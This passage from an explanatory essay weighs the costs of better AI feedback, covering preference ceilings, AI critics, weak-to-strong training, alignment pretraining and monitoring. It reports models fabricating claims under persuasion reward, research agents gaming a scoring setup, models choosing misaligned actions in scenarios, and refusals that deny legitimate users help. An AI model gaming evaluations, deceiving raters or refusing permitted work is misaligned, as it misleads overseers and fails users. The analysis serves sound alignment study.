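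The 2024 experiment therefore resembles the worst case in the example above, in which the model can rarely be right and the reward can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. This makes it poor evidence of how often well-run RLHF misleads people. The corrected run is more useful to a developer because it suggests that giving the judge the relevant text can help where more labels could not.

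In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), small Qwen models earned reward only by shifting a listener's beliefs. After 100 training steps with a stubborn listener, they made more than six fabricated claims per game, up from about one. An ordinary preference label depends only partly on persuasion, but that part grows as the judge becomes less able to check the answer.

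### The preference ceiling

A fixed set of labels can also fall behind the model it is meant to improve. Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) report this in *OOD-MMSafe* for models that take both images and text. Their test has 455 images, each paired with an innocent-sounding question that has a hidden danger. An invented example is a photo of bleach and ammonia with a question about how to get a bathroom clean. A model fails if it does not notice the danger.

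The team used DPO to train three models on BeaverTails-V, a public set of safety preferences. The weakest, LLaVA-1.5-7B, failed 14.1 points less often afterwards, while the strongest, Qwen3-VL-4B, failed slightly more often (a gain of −1.5%). The team calls this a preference ceiling and thinks that once a model's reasoning is better than that in the dataset's preferred answers, training on those answers holds it back. Punctuation made up 56.1% of the tokens whose probabilities changed most in Qwen3-VL-4B, which suggests that it learned more about format than about danger.

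The team's detailed results are more mixed. The table shows failure rates in percent. It also covers a second preference dataset, SPA-VL, and untrained models given written safety rules in the prompt.

| Model | Before training | After SPA-VL | After BeaverTails-V | Rules in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82.6 | 84.4 | 70.5 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 67.5 | 69.0 | 78.7 | 16.7 |

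The paper attributes the 1.5-point loss to BeaverTails-V, but in these results that figure matches the loss from SPA-VL, and the loss from BeaverTails-V is 11.2 points. The smaller loss is about seven questions and could easily be due to chance, while the larger is about 51 questions. SPA-VL also failed to help the weaker Qwen model, so a ceiling that only strong models reach can't explain both SPA-VL results.

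The best evidence for a ceiling is that BeaverTails-V helped the older Qwen model and harmed the newer one, but this is one comparison between two small models that differ in size and training. The team also did not collect new labels on the newer model's own answers, which is the usual remedy when training data is out of date. The study gives good reason to test an old preference dataset before using it on a new model, but it does not show that feedback in general stops working.

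### Expert labellers and AI critics

A developer can pay for judges who know more and have more time. At the prices used earlier, a doctor's label costs about thirty times as much as a general annotator's, and experts still miss errors. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a case in which a lawyer cited decisions that did not exist and the trial court relied on them in its order. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the errors researchers had planted and objected to 10% of the correct ratings.

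Experts also disagree with one another. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), three PhD-level social scientists used the same written standard to grade the results of 280 runs of an AI research system, and their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.67. They probably disagreed in part about what makes a study credible, so a developer who hires experts still has to decide whose standard to follow.

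Alternatively, an AI critic can point out possible errors and leave a person to decide which are real. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to do this for code. Contractors planted subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, described each bug, and ranked several critiques of the altered code. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, then used that model to train the critic with PPO. Planting the bugs makes the rankings more reliable, because someone who already knows where a bug is can easily tell whether a critique has found it.

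CriticGPT caught more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and took about 50 minutes per review. The team also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, people who read its critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a much lower rating, while second contractors who worked without critiques gave such low ratings 6% of the time. Part of that difference comes from the critic selecting which answers were rechecked, which is itself useful.

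The critic also reported more nonexistent bugs than people did. People who worked with it wrote reviews that were about as thorough as the critic's but reported fewer nonexistent bugs, so they mainly helped by rejecting false alarms. McAleese and colleagues did not test whether labels made with the critic's help would train a better model.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested fact-checking on 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. An AI checker with web search was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of human raters 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Showing the raters the evidence the AI had found raised it to 91.3%.

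With only the AI's evidence, the raters did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. When they also saw its reasoning and verdict, they tended to accept its mistakes. In a later round, when the raters had more practice, the evidence no longer helped, and showing the AI's full output with its confidence made them less accurate. A developer who relies on this kind of help therefore has to keep testing it.

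These figures give a rough estimate of the cost of better judgement. Raters who saw the evidence made about 15 judgements an hour, and each sentence received about six judgements, which took about 25 minutes in total. The 280 difficult sentences would therefore take about 120 hours, for a net gain of 67 correct labels over the AI's. At $15 an hour, each additional correct label would cost about $27, compared with about a cent for an ordinary AI label.

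Replacing the human raters with AI judges would save that money, but explanations can mislead AI judges too. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) analysed 4,551 judgements on compliance tasks and found that elaborate explanations of how the work was done led some AI judges to reject correct work.

### Written rules and automatic checks

Written rules can replace a vague question, such as which of two answers about cleaning products is safer, with several easier ones, such as whether an answer warns against mixing them. In the tests by Wen, Yang and colleagues, adding rules to the prompt cut Qwen3-VL-4B's failures from 67.5% to 16.7% without any labels. The older Qwen model improved much less, which suggests that rules mostly draw on knowledge the model already has. The team also wrote separate rules for each category of danger, so the rules probably indicated what kind of danger to look for.

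Including long rules in every prompt requires more computation for every request. The team therefore trained the models to behave as if they had the rules, by giving more weight to tokens that the rules made more probable. Qwen3-VL-4B then failed only 5.7% of the time without any rules in the prompt. But about a quarter of the training examples came from the same process that produced the test questions, so the result may not fully carry over to other dangers.

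People still have to decide what the rules should require, what to do when two conflict, and whether the model has applied them sensibly. This work takes far fewer hours than labelling thousands of pairs, but a mistake in a rule affects every answer the rule covers.

Automated test results don't depend on how confident or readable the code looks, but they are only as good as the tests. Wen, Zhong and colleagues rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests and got programs that merely looked right. The full benchmark has an average of 34 tests per problem, written by people without a time limit. Someone also has to decide what the program should do before anyone can write a test.

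### Weak supervision of stronger models

Researchers have also looked for training methods that work when the judge is less capable than the model. To study this, they use a small model in place of the human judge. The small model, the teacher, labels examples, and a larger model, the student, trains on those labels. The result is usually reported as

performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

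The ceiling is the larger model's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) summarises the 2023 experiments by Burns and colleagues, in which a GPT-4-level model trained only on labels from a GPT-2-level model recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between them. One explanation is that the stronger model already has the relevant knowledge from pretraining and needs the labels mainly to learn which task to do.

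With enough training, the student learns the teacher's mistakes too. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites an earlier finding that training has to stop early to prevent this. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism* cites large experiments in which adding more teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the gain. More of these labels can therefore do harm, even when they cost almost nothing.

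Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a chat preference task and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 in five days for about $18,000. They could submit unlimited attempts for scoring, which may have inflated the figure, so results on new tasks are better evidence. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. But one of the leading methods produced no clear improvement when the team tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system.

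The agents also tried to game the score. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. Another ran the code it was supposed to judge and read off the result. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries.

All these scores depend on a test set with correct labels. A developer whose model does work that nobody can judge would have no such test set, and would have to assume that a method proven on easier tasks still works. A small model's mistakes also may not resemble a person's. A bias that people share is probably easier for a student model to learn than scattered errors.

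### Alignment data in pretraining

Developers can also try to shape a model's behaviour before anyone judges its answers. For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and added synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well in high-stakes situations. These made up about 1% of the training text. In invented scenarios, the models then chose between two actions, such as making a successor loyal to its developers or to the model's own goals. The added documents reduced misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, and from 40% to 6% on scenarios the documents did not cover.

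The effect of the extra documents persisted through supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on these documents made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of pretraining achieved most of the benefit, so a developer doesn't have to restart pretraining.

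The models lost at most 4 points on average across seven ability tests. A full run took about 20,000 processor hours, or $80,000 at $4 an hour, so 1% more text would add about $800 in training, plus the cost of generating it, which is cheaper than expert labels. But the models were small, and choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well during a long task. People still had to decide which behaviour the documents should present as good, which is harder when reasonable people disagree about the right action.

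### Whether judging stays easier than producing

The future cost of better judgement depends partly on whether judging an answer stays easier than producing one. McAleese and colleagues note that people can usually evaluate an answer faster and more easily than write an ideal one. A contractor can recognise a good frog story without being able to write it, and running a program's tests takes seconds. If judging stays easier, people can supervise models somewhat more capable than themselves, especially with help from AI critics that improve along with the models.

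McAleese and colleagues nevertheless expected that even experienced experts would soon be unable to reliably assess models' answers. Supervision depends on how well people can judge compared with how well models can write, and models are improving much faster than people. Reviewers in the CriticGPT study already needed about 50 minutes to check a short piece of code, far longer than a model takes to write one.

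AI judges are improving too, but they are far from reliable on research. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took plans for experiments from published machine learning papers and made copies with one serious flaw, typically changing about 2% of the text. A judge had to pick the sound plan twice, with the order reversed the second time. Claude Opus 5 was right both times for 77.9% of the 1,858 pairs, compared with 25% for guessing. Its accuracy on research plans in general may be higher, because the team had removed pairs that models found easy and estimated that only 86% of the rest were valid. But the judge sometimes made the familiar mistake of preferring a flawed plan because it was more specific or more conventional.

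Anthropic draws a similar lesson from its automated researchers. If AI agents can produce and test ideas cheaply, checking that the results are sound could become the bottleneck in alignment research.

Neither view seems right for all tasks. Judging is much easier when the judge has something the writer lacked, such as tests, a source or knowledge of where a bug is. Judging can be harder than writing when the flaw is a missing control in an otherwise convincing plan. Developers can therefore expect to pay more for judgement as models take on longer and more open-ended work, though nobody has measured how fast that cost is rising.

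### Costs that perfect feedback would not remove

Some of the alignment tax would remain even if every label were correct and free. At least one study has measured the part due to refusals. For the parts due to run-time checks and conflicts between values, this section relies on argument and rough arithmetic.

Perfect feedback would remove mistaken refusals but not intended ones. A chemist with a legitimate reason to ask about a dangerous compound goes without useful help when a model declines, even if declining is the right policy. In *Tampered ML*, Claude Fable 5 declined to answer 7.8% of the items. It scored 79.6% on the rest, or 73.5% if refusals count as errors. That 6-point difference is a loss to anyone who wants research plans checked. The study doesn't establish how many of the refusals Anthropic intended, so the difference is an upper limit on the loss that would remain with perfect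 feedback.

Developers would still want to check the model in use, because people keep inventing new attacks and a model that passed every test may meet an untested situation. Jain and colleagues add that more capable models might learn to deceive the people and systems that rate them. If a second model with a tenth as many weights reads every prompt and answer, it adds roughly 10% to the computing, a 10% tax by Leike's conversion. Checking an answer before the user sees it also adds a delay. If the check wrongly blocks one request in a thousand, a service that receives ten million requests a day turns away 10,000 harmless ones.

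Better feedback can't resolve conflicts between values either. A nurse and a person in crisis might both ask for the lethal dose of a common painkiller, in the same words. With perfect feedback, a developer would know which answer is best for each, but the model can't distinguish them, so it must either risk endangering the person in crisis or fail the nurse. Someone has to decide how much inconvenience to nurses is acceptable to prevent one death. Jain and colleagues argue that people will have to keep making such choices because human values keep changing and people are by definition the best judges of what they want.
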